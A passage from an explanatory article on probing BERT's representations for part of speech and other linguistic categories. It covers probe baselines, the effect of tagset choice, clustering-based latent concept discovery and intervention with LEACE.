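That conclusion is plausible, but the way they defined the two groups weakens it. The syntactic group combines part of speech, type of dependency link and depth with the word's position in the sentence and the sentence's word count. BERT adds a position vector to every token at layer 0, so some of the "syntactic" contribution may come from position alone. There is also no separate figure for part of speech or depth.

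The word features, which are fastText vectors, are also incomplete. A linear classifier could predict part of speech from them with only 63% accuracy, although the word itself usually determines its part of speech. Some of the information attributed to part of speech may therefore be information about the word that the vectors lack.

We also can't safely conclude that words matter more than syntax, because a group of features can look more important simply by having more numbers in it. In a speech model, compressing the word features from 100 numbers to 25 reduced their contribution to 57% of its original size, and compressing them to 10 reduced it to 29%. Shen and colleagues point out this problem and stress that the method finds associations and can't show what a model uses.

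### The choice of categories

A category test can only find categories that someone has defined, and its result depends on how they divide the words. In Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' experiments with LEACE, removing 45 fine parts of speech lowered accuracy on visible words by 23 points, while removing 12 coarse ones lowered it by only 4. Fine tags separate "walk" from "walked", a distinction BERT needs to reproduce the exact word. An estimate of how much BERT relies on part of speech therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the tagset.

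Unequal category sizes can be just as misleading. In the experiments of Elazar and colleagues, a linear probe correctly labelled the entity type of 93.5% of words and the fine part of speech of 89.5%. But 86% of the words are not part of any entity, while the most common part of speech covers only 13%. Compared with always guessing the most common category, the probe made 53% fewer errors on entity type and 88% fewer on part of speech. Sampling each category equally, as Mamou and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

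The results also depend on the choice of text. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* tests BERT on 80 frequent words from the Penn Treebank. Its findings for words such as "the" and "shares" may reveal little about how BERT represents a rarer word such as "flightless".

All the annotated text in that study is English, and some of the categories only make sense in English. For example, Turkish expresses "can" with a verb ending, so there is often no separate word to tag as a modal. The semantic tags were meant to work across languages, but they are based on only four European ones. Results can differ between languages even when the tagset is suitable, as Aduah and Meyer found with Igbo.

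Some boundaries between categories are disputed even in English, such as the one between nouns and adjectives for words like "hypertext". When a probe's prediction differs from the annotation on such a word, the model's vectors may reflect a reasonable alternative.

The model's own divisions may also be broader than the standard ones. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines sparse-autoencoder features that are active unusually often. Broad parts of speech, such as all nouns, poorly predicted when these features were active. A single group of "meaningful words" (nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) did better, scoring about 0.8 for many features in early layers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

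### Clustering first and naming afterwards

An alternative is to cluster the vectors first and label the clusters afterwards. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) grouped the vectors of about 210,000 word occurrences from news text into 1,000 clusters at each layer. The method starts with every vector in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger least increases the variation within clusters.

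They then compared the top-layer clusters with standard labels. A cluster counted as a match if at least 90% of its words had the same label, and it could match more than one kind of label.

| Kind of label | Matching clusters |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | 30% |
| Capitalisation | 23% |
| Semantic tag | 10% |
| Detailed syntactic category | 9% |
| Type of phrase | 6% |
| WordNet category | 4% |

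When the researchers merged the part-of-speech tags into nine broad categories, the share of clusters that matched one rose from 30% to 50%. Many of the original mismatches were therefore clusters that mixed finer categories, such as singular and plural nouns. The researchers did not compare the clusters with a separate set of entity types or with dependency depth.

Clusters that match no standard label can still make sense. Three annotators looked at 279 of the top-layer clusters and judged 87% of them meaningful, with substantial but far from perfect agreement. They needed 174 labels, 152 of which described meaning. Some clusters were narrower than any standard category. BERT separated decimal numbers in percentages from those in sums of money, although the Penn Treebank has one tag for both. Other clusters contained places in Germany, and one grouped words for mothers and grandmothers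 with "housekeeper" and "maid", a gender stereotype that a test based on standard labels would have missed.

The low share of matches does not prove that BERT ignores standard categories. To save memory, Dalvi and colleagues left out closed-class words and any word that occurred more than 10 times. Removing part of speech does the most damage in closed classes, and their few word forms would probably have produced many matching clusters. Mamou and colleagues made almost the opposite selection, using 80 frequent words, so the two studies describe different parts of BERT's vocabulary. On the other hand, taggers built on BERT supplied several of the labels, including part of speech, which may have inflated the agreement.

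*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) reports that 87% of BERT's top-layer clusters match a part of speech, much higher than the 30% for ordinary BERT. The models there seem to have had extra training on tagging, which would push their vectors towards the tags, so the two figures are not comparable.

Bondielli and colleagues also started from units learned without labels. They found no sparse-autoencoder feature in Llama 3 that corresponds to a whole part of speech. Both results suggest that standard categories are partly visible in the vectors but are not their basic units.

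Dalvi and colleagues' clustering needs about 400 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 vectors. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) scales better because it replaces the clustering with a network that learns a fixed list of codes and assigns each vector to the nearest one. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) applies clustering to models of programming languages. It uses both people and language models to name the clusters, and reduces 1,724 initial labels to 43.

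As that reduction shows, clustering still requires people to decide how many clusters to make, which words to include and when two names mean the same thing. But people make these decisions after the vectors have been grouped, so an unexpected category could appear.

### What a sound claim has to state

Elazar and colleagues found that a linear probe trained on 100,000 words identified the coarse part of speech of 92.3% of visible words and 84.4% of hidden ones, using vectors from BERT's top layer. The claim that "BERT encodes part of speech" leaves out these details, which readers need to judge it.

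Always guessing the most common tag would get 31.8%, which is a fair baseline for hidden words but far too low for visible ones. A better baseline for visible words is to guess each word's most frequent tag. This gets about 92% even on the finer Penn tags, so context may have contributed little to the 92.3% accuracy on visible words.

A claim that compares layers should state the training size, because changing that size can reverse the comparison, as it did for visible words in Mamou and colleagues' tests.

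Showing that BERT *uses* part of speech also requires an intervention. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues removed the coarse tags with LEACE, BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden words fell from 57.0% to 50.4%, compared with 56.7% after random removal. This supports the claim that BERT's output layer uses coarse part of speech, or something closely correlated with it, for these predictions.
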